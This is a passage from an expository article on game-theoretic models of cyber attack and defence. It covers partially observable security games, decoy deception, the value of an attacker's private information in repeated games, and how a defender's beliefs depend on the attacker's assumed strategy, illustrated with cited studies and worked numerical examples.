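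The argument also assumes that the rest of the game is correct. Hammar and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Security researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. Its makers had designed it to destroy, and the mistake delayed effective responses. A defender who has the wrong consequences in $R$ and $T$ has computed a floor for a different game, and assuming a fully informed attacker does not correct that error. Hammar and colleagues keep the fully informed attacker but let both players hold mistaken views of the game and revise them as evidence comes in.

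### A reduction to a game with nothing hidden

In *Partially-Observable Security Games for Attack-Defence Analysis in Software Systems*, Khakpour and Parker apply the robustness argument to defender objectives such as keeping the probability of a compromise below 0.1, rather than to a discounted total. They note that a defender who wins against a fully informed attacker also wins against a partially informed one. Similarly, an attacker who cannot win against a partially informed defender cannot win against a fully informed one.

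The model starts from an attack graph, a map of the steps by which an attacker can use one capability to gain another. In one example, the attacker wants to crash a server. They first try to access its remote login service, which succeeds with probability 0.8, and then try to exploit a flaw in that service, which succeeds with probability 0.74. The defender has a set of response rules. One removes an attacker's control of a machine and patches the flaw that allowed it, which succeeds with probability 0.85. The players take turns, and the defender sees only some of the attacker's steps.

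To solve this game, Khakpour and Parker convert it into one in which the defender sees everything. They merge each chain of invisible steps with the visible step that follows it and multiply the probabilities. For example, if the defender cannot see the attacker gain access to the login service but can see the crash, the two steps become one that succeeds with probability $0.8\times0.74\approx0.59$. PRISM-games, an existing program for fully observed games, then finds the defender's strategy.

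The conversion provably preserves the answer under certain conditions. The defender must be able to see every attacker capability that can trigger a defence. The objective must be one for the defender to achieve, and it may refer only to things the defender can see. It may not mention the number of steps, presumably because merging steps changes the count.

The condition on triggers removes most of the difficulty of a one-sided game. A defender with an ambiguous alert log has to decide whether a 64% chance of an intruder justifies resetting every password. In Khakpour and Parker's restricted class, a defence responds to something the defender has seen the attacker gain, so the defender doesn't need a belief. Their method therefore suits decisions about how to respond to confirmed detections, but it doesn't address what to do about suspicions.

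The program is fast within that class. On a network of 16 hosts, it took at most about two minutes to check models with up to 1.4 million states. Hidden information makes the game smaller here, because the conversion drops steps the defender could never have responded to. In most games, hidden information makes solving harder. In one experiment, making four of the attacker's actions invisible cut the model from about 9.7 million states and transitions to 0.6 million.

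The results also depend heavily on when the defender can act. In a test scenario with an attack on a database server, the defender could respond only after certain types of attacker action. With two such types, the defender could guarantee at best a 0.31 probability of blocking the attack. With four types this rose to 0.67, and with six only to 0.68.

In *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022), an earlier version of the work, Khakpour and Parker wrote that they knew of no practical method or tool for analysing partially observable games. The 2017 algorithm for one-sided games already existed, but it maximises discounted rewards and cannot check objectives like theirs.

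### What pessimism does to deception

The loss of 0.25 in the two-server example is small, but the assumption can cause a much larger loss when the defender's best tools work by misleading the attacker. Suppose a company sets up a decoy server full of worthless files. If the state records which servers are decoys, the attacker in a one-sided game knows this one is fake and avoids it. A company that used the model to decide whether to buy decoys would conclude that they are nearly useless, but only because the model assumes the attacker can already identify them.

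Some deception is still possible, because the attacker cannot see the defender's current action. A decoy can catch an attacker in the same stage that the defender sets it up, and Horák uses this to place decoys against an intruder moving through a network. The model excludes lasting deception. Huang and Zhu (2018) instead give both sides incomplete information, arguing that decoy servers and fake files leave a real attacker uncertain. Horák also concedes that in some games the only way to win is to reason about the opponent's uncertainty.

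### When the defender is the better-informed side

One response is to keep the one-sided model and swap the roles. Horák, Zhu and Bošanský did this in *Manipulating Adversary’s Belief* (2017), with a game in which the attacker does not know whether the defender has detected them. Horák gives the details in his thesis.

The network has three layers, with public services in the first, confidential data in the second and the controls of physical equipment in the third. The attacker starts outside. At each stage they can wait, break into the next layer, quietly steal data from the current one, or do immediate damage, which reveals them and forces them to start again from outside. Software detects a break-in with probability 0.2 and a theft with probability 0.1. After a detection, the defender can either block the attacker, which removes them from the network, or "engage" them by pretending to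 have noticed nothing while feeding them false data.

Horák counts the defender's losses, so the rewards below have the opposite sign. The attacker is in layer $i$.

| Attacker's action | Not detected | Detected, defender engages | Detected, defender blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in further | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Steal data | −15$i$ | +2 | 0 |
| Do immediate damage | −25$i$ | −25$i$ | 0 |

The positive numbers reflect what the defender learns about the attacker's methods. Engaging makes theft harmless but does not stop immediate damage, so the defender wants the attacker to keep stealing.

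The attacker knows which layer they are in but not whether the defender has detected them. The model treats the defender as fully informed, even though they know nothing about the attacker until the first detection. This is harmless before detection because the defender has no decisions to make until then. After detection, Horák assumes that the defender can reconstruct the attack from the traces it left.

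With a discount factor of 0.95, the defender's optimal strategy yields an expected total of −282.154. Always blocking as soon as possible, which Horák describes as common practice, yields −429.375, so the optimal strategy reduces the loss by about a third. If the defender always blocks, an attacker who is still inside can be confident that nobody has noticed them and can steal real data without worrying. Always engaging leads the attacker to suspect that the data is worthless and do immediate damage instead.

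The optimal strategy mixes the two. The defender becomes less likely to engage as the attacker grows more suspicious, and is more likely to engage in the third layer than in the first, because an attacker close to the goal worries less about being deceived. Against this strategy, the attacker's belief that the defender has detected them settles at 0.4968. Stealing is still tempting at that level, because a theft in the third layer gains the attacker 45 if nobody has noticed them and loses them 2 if the defender is engaging them, an average gain of about 22.

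Horák also measured how long the defender waits before blocking an attacker who plays a best response and does not leave voluntarily. The average was 4.577 stages after the first alert. He suggests that the defender could use this time to check that the suspect is not an innocent user. The calculation does not include this benefit, because the game has no innocent users or false alarms.

The detection rates and rewards came from a discussion with an expert, and the case study covers a single example network, so the size of the improvement means little for any particular company. More generally, the robustness argument now works in the attacker's favour. A defender who misreads the traces has fewer strategies available than the fully informed defender in the model, so they can guarantee at most −282.154 and possibly less. The deception game also depends on the alert log being secret. An attacker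 who can read it, as the attacker in the usual one-sided game can, would know about the detection at once.

### How long a deception lasts

Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, study how an attacker gradually sees through a deception. Both players know how far the attacker has advanced along a five-step path to a critical server. Only the defender knows which of three modes the network is in: no deception, a banner with misleading information, or a more elaborate set of fake data paths. Each mode changes the attacker's chances of advancing, so the attacker can use Bayes' rule to infer which one is active. Yang and Zhu define a "window of superiority" as the stages in which the probability the attacker assigns to the true mode is at or below some threshold.

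The defender can switch modes a limited number of times and cannot reuse a technique. In an example with 20 stages, a defender who cannot switch has a negative expected total in every mode. One well-timed switch makes the expected total positive, and a second raises it further. Yang and Zhu also simulated 10-stage contests, 200 for each strategy. A defender who used the fake data paths throughout ended with a negative total in more than a quarter of the contests, while one who made two well-timed switches always ended with a positive total.

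Yang and Zhu compare this to Parrondo's paradox, in which a player wins by alternating between two losing games. The explanation seems simpler than that, since each deception works at first and the defender replaces it before it stops working. Part of the benefit also comes from how they set up the planning problem. When they compute the best times to switch, they count a stage's reward only if the attacker's belief in the true mode is below the threshold, so a deception that the attacker has seen through is worth nothing by definition. *When to Deceive* (2025) has a similarly structured model, in which deception techniques cost money and may lose their effect over time.

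Yang and Zhu also tried attackers who reason badly. One type sticks to earlier beliefs, and another considers only the latest evidence. The defender, who knew about these biases, did better against both types than against an attacker who used Bayes' rule correctly. So assuming that the attacker draws the right conclusions from what they see can be cautious, even in a model built around the attacker's ignorance.

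### Secrets on both sides

In many conflicts, each side knows something that the other does not. Horák and Bošanský (2019), in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, allow for this while still avoiding nested beliefs. In their model, the defender has a private state $s_1$ and the attacker a private state $s_2$. Each player sees their own state and chooses an action in private. The attacker's state and action produce a signal $o_1$ about the attacker, with probability $Z_1(o_1\mid s_2,a_2)$, and the defender's state and action produce a signal $o_2$ about the defender in the same way. Both players see both signals. Each private state then changes with a probability that depends on that player's own state and action and on the two signals.

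Horák and Bošanský use patrolling as an example. An intruder waits outside a building and can see the guard at only some points on the route. The guard knows which points are visible, so two steps after walking out of view, the guard can work out which positions the intruder considers possible and use that uncertainty.

Let $b_1$ be the defender's belief about the attacker's state and $\pi_2(a_2\mid s_2)$ the attacker's strategy for the current stage. After the signals, the defender's new belief in a state $s_2'$ is proportional to

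$$\sum_{s_2,a_2} b_1(s_2)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s_2)\,Z_1(o_1\mid s_2,a_2)\,T_2(s_2'\mid s_2,a_2,o_1,o_2).$$

The defender's own state and action do not appear in this formula. They affect the attacker's state only through the public signals, so the defender learns nothing more about the attacker from them after seeing the signals. The attacker knows everything in the formula and can repeat the calculation. The same holds with the roles reversed, so each player always knows what the other believes, although neither knows the other's state.

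The value of the game now depends on both beliefs. Horák and Bošanský prove that it is convex in the defender's belief and concave in the attacker's, so a public hint about the attacker's state can only help the defender on average, and a public hint about the defender's state can only hurt. A guard whom the intruder sees only some of the time can therefore guarantee at least as high a value as one whom the intruder sees all the time. This model can measure the difference, which the usual one-sided game can't do because it doesn't represent the intruder's uncertainty.

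The drawback is that neither side can learn anything about the other in secret. The model does not allow an alert that only the defender sees, which rules out the three-layer deception game. The signal about the attacker also depends only on the attacker's state and action, so a defender cannot inspect one server more closely and see more in the same stage. These restrictions are natural for a guard in plain view at known points, but much less so for a company's detection software.

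The games are also harder to solve, because the algorithm has to approximate a function of two beliefs instead of one. Horák and Bošanský solved all 200 of their patrolling games to within 1% of the largest possible loss in under 10 hours each, and most of them in less than 20 minutes. They had less success with a game of laser tag in which neither player knows where the other is until the tagger fires, which reveals a line of possible positions. On a three-by-three grid, the algorithm needed less than eight seconds. On a four-by-four grid with three obstacles, 16 of 20 games failed to reach the required precision within five hours. The games it could handle had hundreds of states, compared with more than 4,000 in the largest one-sided games from 2017.

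## What the attacker's knowledge is worth once it is used

An attacker profits from a secret only by acting on it, and the defender may then infer the secret from those actions. How much of the advantage the attacker keeps depends on the game, and in some games the attacker does best in the long run by behaving as if they did not know the secret.

Aumann and Maschler worked out what a player's private knowledge is worth once it is used, for games in which the state never changes. Their informed player maximises, so it is easier to count the attacker's gains first and convert them to the defender's rewards afterwards.

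### Two servers, one of them vulnerable

As before, one of two servers is vulnerable, each is equally likely to be that one, and the attacker knows which it is. This time the servers, A and B, are equally valuable and the contest repeats. In every round the attacker hits one server and the defender guards one. The attacker gains 1 by hitting the vulnerable server while the defender guards the other, and gains nothing otherwise. The defender then sees which server the attacker hit, but not whether the attack did damage.

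In a single round, the attacker should hit the vulnerable server. The defender guards the wrong one half the time, so the attacker gains 1/2 on average. In a longer contest, the defender learns from the first hit which server to guard, so the attacker gains nothing afterwards. An attacker who picks a server at random each round hits the vulnerable one half the time and finds it unguarded in half of those cases, for an average gain of 1/4. The defender learns nothing from random hits, so the attacker can keep gaining an average of 1/4 every round.

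With a discount factor $\gamma$, using the secret immediately is worth 1/2 in total, and hiding it forever is worth $\tfrac14/(1-\gamma)$. The two plans are worth the same when $\gamma=1/2$.

Mixtures can do better than either. Let the attacker hit the vulnerable server with probability $q$ in the first round, where $q$ is at least 1/2, and make no further use of the secret after that. The first round yields $q/2$. A defender who expects this plan then believes with probability $q$ that the server just hit is the vulnerable one. Against that belief the attacker can still gain $q(1-q)$ per round without using the secret again, for a total of

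$$\frac{q}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,q(1-q).$$

At $\gamma=1/2$, $q=1$ and $q=1/2$ both give a total of 0.5, but $q=3/4$ gives 0.5625. Using the secret fully ($q=1$) is optimal only if $\gamma$ is 1/3 or less. Perfect concealment ($q=1/2$) is never optimal with discounting, because a slight bias towards the vulnerable server raises the immediate gain in proportion to the bias but reduces later gains only in proportion to its square. The improvement is tiny for a patient attacker. At $\gamma=0.9$, the best $q$ in this formula is about 0.53, which raises the total from 2.5 to 2.507.

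If both players know which round is the last, the attacker can hide the secret until then and use it when revealing it can no longer hurt later payoffs. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, calculated the best possible average for contests of up to five rounds and had people play the game for money. The payoffs in their game are ten times those below.

| Rounds | Best possible average gain | Hiding until the last round | Informed players in the laboratory | Players without the secret |
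|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.314 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.353 | 0.285 |
| 4 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 0.307 | 0.300 | 0.265 | 0.210 |

In contests of up to three rounds, hiding its knowledge until the last round is optimal for the attacker. In longer contests, the attacker does very slightly better by leaking a little earlier.

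At every game length, the 33 informed players in the experiment did better than a control group without the secret. But they hid the secret poorly, so their opponents chose the right defence more often than would have been possible against optimal play. If real intruders make the same mistake, a defender who watches for it can do better than the worst-case guarantee. Whether they do is far from certain, since people playing for a few euros in a laboratory may not resemble professional intruders.

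### The long-run value

Let $p$ be the probability that A is the vulnerable server. If the attacker ignores the secret, a hit on an unguarded A gains $p$ on average and a hit on an unguarded B gains $1-p$. The attacker does best to hit A with probability $1-p$, which makes the two defences equally good. The value is then

$$u(p)=p(1-p),$$

or 1/4 when $p=1/2$.

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives a full proof of Aumann and Maschler's theorem. It applies to any finite set of states and any payoffs, as long as the state stays fixed and each player sees the other's past actions. For an informed maximiser, the long-run average value is

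$$v(p)=\operatorname{cav}u(p),$$

the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. One can picture a string stretched tightly over the graph of $u$. It follows the graph where the graph bulges upwards and runs straight across any dip. The graph of $p(1-p)$ has no dip, so the string lies on it everywhere. The attacker's long-run gain is therefore 1/4 per round, exactly what an attacker without the secret would get.

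The difference $\operatorname{cav}u(p)-u(p)$ is what the secret is worth per round in the long run. It is zero here, but it can be positive if the signs of the payoffs are reversed. Suppose a former administrator left a trap on one of the servers, and only the attacker knows which. The attacker loses 1 by hitting the trapped server, unless the defender is guarding it and turns the attacker away before the trap can work. An attacker who ignores the secret gets $u(p)=-p(1-p)$ per round, which is −1/4 when $p=1/2$. The attacker can avoid any loss by always hitting the other server. This soon reveals where the trap is, but the defender cannot gain from knowing it. Since $u$ is now zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and negative in between, $\operatorname{cav}u=0$, and the secret is worth 1/4 per round when $p=1/2$.

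### Giving away part of the secret

Aumann and Maschler also found games in which the attacker should reveal only some of what they know. In the following example, which Renault also uses, the state is $a$ or $b$ with equal probability. The attacker chooses between two actions, Top and Bottom, and the defender between three. The numbers are the attacker's gains.

| State | Attacker | Left | Middle | Right |
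|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| $a$ | Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| $b$ | Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| $b$ | Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the defender learns the state, the attacker gets nothing, because the defender plays Middle in $a$ and Left in $b$. The attacker does no better by ignoring the state, because when $a$ and $b$ are equally likely, the defender can play Right, which gives an average of zero whatever the attacker does.

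Suppose instead that the attacker chooses an action at random at the start and repeats it for ever, picking Top with probability 3/4 in state $a$ and 1/4 in state $b$. A defender who knows this plan and sees Top will think $a$ is 75% likely. Against Top, the three defences now give the attacker averages of 3, 1 and 1. Bottom works the same way with the states reversed, so the attacker averages at least 1 per round. The defender has learned enough about the state that Right no longer holds the attacker to zero, but not enough to play Left or Middle safely.

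Renault calls the general technique splitting. Let $p^k$ be the starting probability of state $k$. Suppose the attacker wants the defender's belief to become $p_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, for several possible signals $s$. The only restriction is that these beliefs must average out to the starting one, $p=\sum_s\lambda_s p_s$. In state $k$, the attacker then sends signal $s$ with probability

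$$x^k(s)=\frac{\lambda_s\,p_s^k}{p^k}.$$

By Bayes' rule, a defender who knows these probabilities arrives at the belief $p_s$. In the example, the attacker wants the defender's belief in state $a$ to be 3/4 or 1/4, each with probability 1/2. The formula gives Top a probability of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34/\tfrac12=3/4$ in state $a$, as above.

Splitting explains why the string runs straight across dips in the graph. In the three-column game, $u$ is 0 at even odds but 1 at both $p=1/4$ and $p=3/4$. Starting from even odds, the attacker can move the defender's belief to one of those two points, make no further use of the secret, and get the average of the two values, which is 1. In general, the attacker can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph.

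The attacker cannot do better than this in the long run, because beliefs can move only so much. Whenever the attacker acts differently in different states, the defender's belief shifts. The expected squares of those shifts in the probability of state $k$ add up to at most $p^k(1-p^k)$ over the whole game, however long it lasts. After enough rounds the attacker must therefore be acting almost independently of the state, and can gain little more than $u$ at whatever belief the defender has reached. Renault turns this into a bound on the average value of a game with $T$ rounds:

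$$v_T(p)\le \operatorname{cav}u(p)+\frac{M}{\sqrt T}\sum_k\sqrt{p^k(1-p^k)},$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute payoff. For the two vulnerable servers at even odds, the bound is $1/4+1/\sqrt T$. It is loose for short contests, since it allows almost 0.7 for five rounds when the true value is 0.307. But it does show that a temporary advantage fades. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) studies games where $u$ is zero at every belief, so that any gain must come from the secret. The attacker's total gain in those games grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because their past actions gradually give the secret away.

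In terms of the defender's rewards, the attacker minimises, $u$ changes sign, and the long-run value is the largest convex function that is nowhere above the new $u$. In the game with one vulnerable server, the defender can guarantee −1/4 per round at even odds. The discounted value of a one-sided game is also convex in the defender's belief.

### A defence that does not need a belief

The argument for the upper bound assumes that the defender updates their belief after every hit, which requires knowing the attacker's strategy. A real defender does not know it, but in these repeated games they can achieve the same long-run guarantee with a strategy that does not use a belief.

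In the two-server game, the defender can track the share of rounds in which the attacker hit A while the defender was guarding B, and the share in which the attacker hit B while the defender was guarding A. The attacker's average gain is the first share if A is vulnerable and the second if B is. The defender does not know which server is vulnerable, so it aims to keep both shares at or below 1/4.

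Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the amounts by which the tallies exceed 1/4, counting zero for a tally that doesn't. The defender guards A with probability

$$\frac{e_A}{e_A+e_B}$$

and may guard either server if both tallies are low enough. By a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956, the expected excess after $T$ rounds is at most $2/\sqrt T$ against any attacker. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that strategies of this type are optimal for the uninformed player in Aumann and Maschler's games.

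The tallies depend on the defender seeing every hit. A defender who relies on alerts may see only a noisy signal of the attacker's actions. The attacker can then use a secret without revealing it, as long as the signals look the same in every state. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) describes Aumann and Maschler's version of the theorem for this case. The value is still $\operatorname{cav}u$, but $u$ is now the value when the attacker may use any strategy that leaves the defender's belief unchanged.

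In the two-server example, if the defender sees nothing, the attacker can hit the vulnerable server every time and gain 1/2 per round forever. If an alert names the right server even 51% of the time, the long-run value falls to 1/4, because any lasting preference for one server would eventually show up in the alerts. The drop is sudden because the long-run value doesn't depend on how quickly the alerts reveal that preference. In a short contest, or with heavy discounting, a detector that is right 51% of the time is nearly useless.

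### When the secret goes out of date

What an attacker knows often goes out of date. If a company has since patched one server and misconfigured another, what the attacker revealed last month may no longer matter. In *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information on one side*, Renault studied games in which the state changes randomly from round to round, with probabilities that neither player can influence, and only the informed player sees each new state. Renault proved that a long-run value still exists and that the uninformed player has an optimal strategy, but left open whether the informed player has one.

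When the state changes over time, the attacker can use information without revealing anything important. If the vulnerable server is redrawn at random in every round, the attacker can hit it each time and gain 1/2, because the defender learns only about a round that is already over. A secret can also have a lasting part and a temporary part. In one of Renault's examples, the state either moves back and forth between $a$ and $b$ or stays at $c$ forever. Revealing whether the current state is $a$ or $b$ does the attacker no lasting harm, but it also tells the defender that the state will never be $c$.

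Renault found no convenient formula for the value, even in a very simple example. That example was the two-server game with a vulnerability that moves. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2005), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, solved part of it. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the vulnerable server stays the same in the next round. For $\rho$ between 1/2 and 2/3, the attacker's long-run average gain is

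$$\frac{\rho}{4\rho-1},$$

which falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as the secret becomes longer-lived. At $\rho=1$ the vulnerability never moves and the value is 1/4 again. The value for $\rho$ is the same as for $1-\rho$, since a weakness that nearly always moves is as predictable as one that nearly always stays.

The attacker's optimal strategy in that range is greedy. In each round, it maximises the immediate gain while keeping the defender indifferent between the two servers, and ignores what the defender will learn. Take $\rho=2/3$. When the defender considers the servers equally likely to be vulnerable, the attacker hits the vulnerable one, and the gain is 1/2. When the defender thinks B is vulnerable with probability 2/3, the attacker always hits A if A is vulnerable but hits B only half the time if B is vulnerable, and the gain is 1/3. The first case occurs in 40% of rounds over the long run,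 which gives the average of 0.4.

The defender's optimal strategy is simpler still and requires remembering only which server the attacker hit last. The defender guards that server with probability $2\rho/(4\rho-1)$, or 80% when $\rho=2/3$.

As secrets last longer, the greedy strategy eventually stops being optimal, but not at a clear threshold. *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (2014) extends the proof that it is optimal up to a $\rho$ of about 0.719 and shows that it is not optimal at about 0.733. Yet Hörner and colleagues had shown that it is optimal at about 0.759, where the attacker gains 0.348 per round. Since even this small game behaves so irregularly, simple formulas for realistic games seem unlikely.

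The timing of the attacker's revelations can matter as well as the amount revealed. Even if the attacker reveals nothing, the defender's belief changes as old evidence becomes less informative about the current state. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) gives an example in which the informed player should hide the state at first and start revealing information once the other player's belief reaches a certain point.

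### When the attacker changes the state

An intruder who breaks into a server changes the state as well as observing it. In *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Li, Langbort and Shamma study games with a fixed number of stages in which only the informed player sees the state and only that player's actions affect it. They apply their results to an intrusion detection problem.

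The informed player again needs only the current state and the uninformed player's belief, plus the stage because the game has a fixed end. The uninformed player can instead track a list with one number per state, the negative of the future payoff it can guarantee from that state. Li and colleagues call this list the regret. Updating it requires the attacker's past actions and the defender's own strategy, but not the attacker's strategy, so the list serves the same purpose as the tallies in the two-server game.

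Linear programs compute both strategies, but the program for the uninformed player grows exponentially with the number of stages. With two states and two attacker actions, each extra stage multiplies its size by four, so ten extra stages multiply it by about a million. The model also leaves out much of what a defender does. The defender sees every attacker action, so there are no false alarms, and cannot change the state, so there are no password resets. A general one-sided game allows both. The formulas above then no longer apply directly, but the attacker still has to weigh an immediate gain against the information it reveals.

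Doing nothing can also reveal information, and an attacker can exploit that. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in a Zero-Sum Stopping Game with Asymmetric Foresight* (De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski, 2026) studies a game in which two players watch a number move randomly between 0 and 1. Either player can stop the game at any time, and it ends anyway if the number reaches 0 or 1. When the game ends, the minimiser pays the maximiser an amount that rises with the number. At any given number, each player would rather the other stopped. The minimiser is the informed player, as in the usual one-sided game, and knows in advance whether the number will end at 0 or 1.

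A minimiser who knows the number will end at 0 never stops, because waiting makes the payment smaller on average. One who knows it will end at 1 has reason to stop at once, before the payment rises, but can do better by bluffing. In equilibrium, this minimiser decides at random whether to stop when the number reaches a new high. Each time the minimiser lets a new high pass, the maximiser becomes more confident that the number is heading for 0 and more willing to stop early, which is what the minimiser wants. The bluff works only because the minimiser sometimes does stop. If the maximiser begins too confident that the number will end at 1, the minimiser must stop at the start with some probability to make continued play convincing.

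De Angelis and colleagues show that this foresight helps the minimiser. In one version, the minimiser pays the current number $x$ if they stop first and only a fixed fraction of it if the maximiser does. Without foresight, the value of the game equals its starting number, because the maximiser can wait for the end. Foresight lets the minimiser push the value below that number.

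## The defender's belief and its dependence on the attacker's strategy

In the stopping game above, the maximiser can learn from the minimiser not stopping at a new high, but only if the maximiser knows how often the minimiser would have stopped there. Similarly, how suspicious an alert should make the defender depends on how likely the attacker was to strike, a probability the defender does not observe.

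### Deriving the update

Suppose the defender holds belief $b$, takes action $a_1$ with probability $\pi_1(a_1)$ and then sees observation $o$. The attacker follows the stage strategy $\pi_2(\cdot\mid s)$. The probability that the stage began in $s$, that the players chose $a_1$ and $a_2$, and that chance then produced $o$ and $s'$ is the product

$$b(s)\,\pi_1(a_1)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2).$$

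The defender cannot see $s$ or $a_2$, so it adds up this product over all of them. Bayes' rule then divides by the total probability of what the defender did see. The factor $\pi_1(a_1)$ appears in every term above and below the line and cancels, so the defender learns nothing from its own random draw. The new belief in $s'$ is

$$b'(s')=\frac{\sum_{s,a_2} b(s)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)}{\sum_{s,a_2,s''} b(s)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,T(o,s''\mid s,a_1,a_2)}.$$

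The three factors in the numerator are the old belief, the attacker's stage strategy and the probability of the observation and the next state under the game's rules. The denominator is the probability of seeing $o$ after taking $a_1$, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in the new belief add up to 1.

The belief update for a POMDP has the same form without $\pi_2$. All its terms describe the environment, which a modeller can in principle measure beforehand. Fixing an attacker strategy turns the game into a POMDP with transition probabilities $\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$. A defender who does this treats the attacker as a random process, like equipment failure, although an attacker, unlike equipment, has reasons to change their behaviour.

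Horák makes a related objection to MacDermed's 2013 proposal to convert certain games with private information into games over beliefs. The players can use the resulting strategies only if they publicly announce the strategies they have been following, which attackers do not do.

### The same alerts, different beliefs

Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that an intrusion is under way. Once an intrusion starts, it continues. If none is under way, the attacker starts one with probability $q$. The defender then sees an alert count, which is high with probability 0.6 during an intrusion and 0.1 otherwise.

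If the defender assumes $q=0.2$, the probability of an intrusion before it looks at the count is $0.1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$. After a high count, the belief is

$$\frac{0.28\times0.6}{0.28\times0.6+0.72\times0.1}=\frac{0.168}{0.240}=0.70.$$

If it assumes $q=0$, the belief is $0.06/(0.06+0.09)=0.40$. The detection software, the network and the count are the same in both calculations.

| Assumed chance that an absent attacker starts | Belief after a high count | Belief after a low count |
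|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 1/9 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

With $q=0.2$, a low count *raises* the belief from 0.10 to 0.15, because the attacker has had another chance to start and a low count is only weak evidence that they did not.

Defenders who make different assumptions about the attacker may still disagree after seeing more data. After ten low counts in a row, a defender who assumes $q=0$ puts the chance of an intrusion at about 0.003%, while one who assumes $q=0.2$ puts it at almost exactly 20%, and further low counts will not change the second estimate. High counts bring their beliefs closer together, to 0.80 and 0.95 after a second one. The assumption about the attacker therefore matters most when counts are low, which is also when a careful intruder would be hardest to notice.

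### A circular problem and its solution

The defender could try to work out $q$ from what the attacker wants, but the attacker's best choice depends on how the defender will respond to alerts. That response depends on the defender's belief, which depends on $q$.

To illustrate the circle with numbers, suppose that the defender in the example sees the count, either resets all passwords or continues, and the game then ends. The defender's reward for a reset is −6 if nobody is inside and 2 if it catches an intruder, because the catch yields evidence. The reward for leaving an intruder inside is −2. Without discounting, resetting is the better choice if the defender's belief that an intruder is inside is above 0.60.

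A defender who assumes that the attacker never starts has a belief of at most 0.40, and so never resets. An attacker who expects no resets should always start. A defender who expects the attacker to always start is certain of an intrusion whatever the count, and so always resets. The attacker should then never start and let the defender waste 6 on resetting. This matches the defender's original assumption, so the reasoning repeats.

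Hammar and colleagues saw something similar in simulation. When each player repeatedly learned a best response to the other's strategy, the defender's expected cost kept oscillating because the players cycled through best responses.

The way out is to look for a pair of strategies and a belief that fit together. Let an absent attacker start with probability 1/9. A high count then gives a belief of exactly 0.60, at which resetting and continuing are equally good, so the defender is willing to randomise. Let it reset with probability 2/3 after a high count and never after a low one. The attacker's expected gains are

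$$\text{start: } 0.6\left(\tfrac13\times2-\tfrac23\times2\right)+0.4\times2=0.4,$$

$$\text{stay out: } 0.1\times\tfrac23\times6=0.4.$$

The attacker is indifferent too, so it is willing to start with probability 1/9. Neither player can gain by switching, and the defender's belief is correct because the attacker behaves as the defender assumes. The defender's expected reward is −0.4.

Longer games work in the same way. In Horák's equation for a single stage, the payoff includes the value of the defender's next belief, which depends on the attacker's strategy for that stage. Solving the equation therefore finds the attacker's strategy and the resulting beliefs together. Strategies and beliefs form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium when the two strategies are best responses to each other in the rest of the game after every history the defender could have, and the beliefs follow from Bayes' rule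 and the attacker's strategy.

Hammar and colleagues prove that their intrusion game has such an equilibrium. The Bayes' rule requirement applies only to histories that can occur in equilibrium. If the defender sees something the assumed strategy makes impossible, the update formula divides zero by zero, so their proof attaches a separate equilibrium to each such history.

### If the attacker does not play the equilibrium

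A real attacker need not start an intrusion with probability 1/9. After a high count, the defender calculates a 0.60 probability of intrusion whatever the attacker's actual strategy. The correct probability is 1 if the attacker always starts and 0.40 if they never do. The defender cannot tell from a single count that its belief is wrong.

Its expected reward is still −0.4 in both cases. The defender resets just often enough to make the attacker's two choices equally valuable, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker picks or how often. The guarantee depends on what the defender does after each count, and on the rules of the game, but not on whether the belief is accurate. (The belief alone would not have told the defender to reset with probability 2/3, since at 0.60 any probability looks equally good.)

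A defender with an inaccurate belief misses opportunities. A defender who knew that the attacker never starts would always continue and lose only 0.2 on average, while one who knew that the attacker always starts would always reset and gain 2.

Horák writes that the defender "cannot trust" its current belief, and designs a method of play whose guarantee does not depend on that belief being correct. Alongside the belief, the defender keeps a list, much like the one in Li and colleagues' games, of the minimum total reward that the rest of its strategy must guarantee from each state. At each stage, the defender considers only plans that meet the minimum for every state, and uses the belief to choose among them. Each plan comes with a new list for the next stage. Horák proves that a defender who starts from a suitable list achieves the minimum against any attacker, even though the method updates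 the belief by assuming that the attacker plays an equilibrium strategy at every stage.

*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) uses a similar precaution in games where both players have private information. Beliefs in these games also depend on both the players' strategies and what the players have seen. The algorithm fixes one player's current strategy, computes the value it guarantees against a best-responding opponent, and uses that pessimistic value to improve the decision at the current stage.

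For a security team, this means that a figure such as "60% chance of an intrusion" is the probability that would be correct if the attacker played the equilibrium strategy. The figure might be badly calibrated against past incidents, and the defence could still be working as intended.

### If the model itself is wrong

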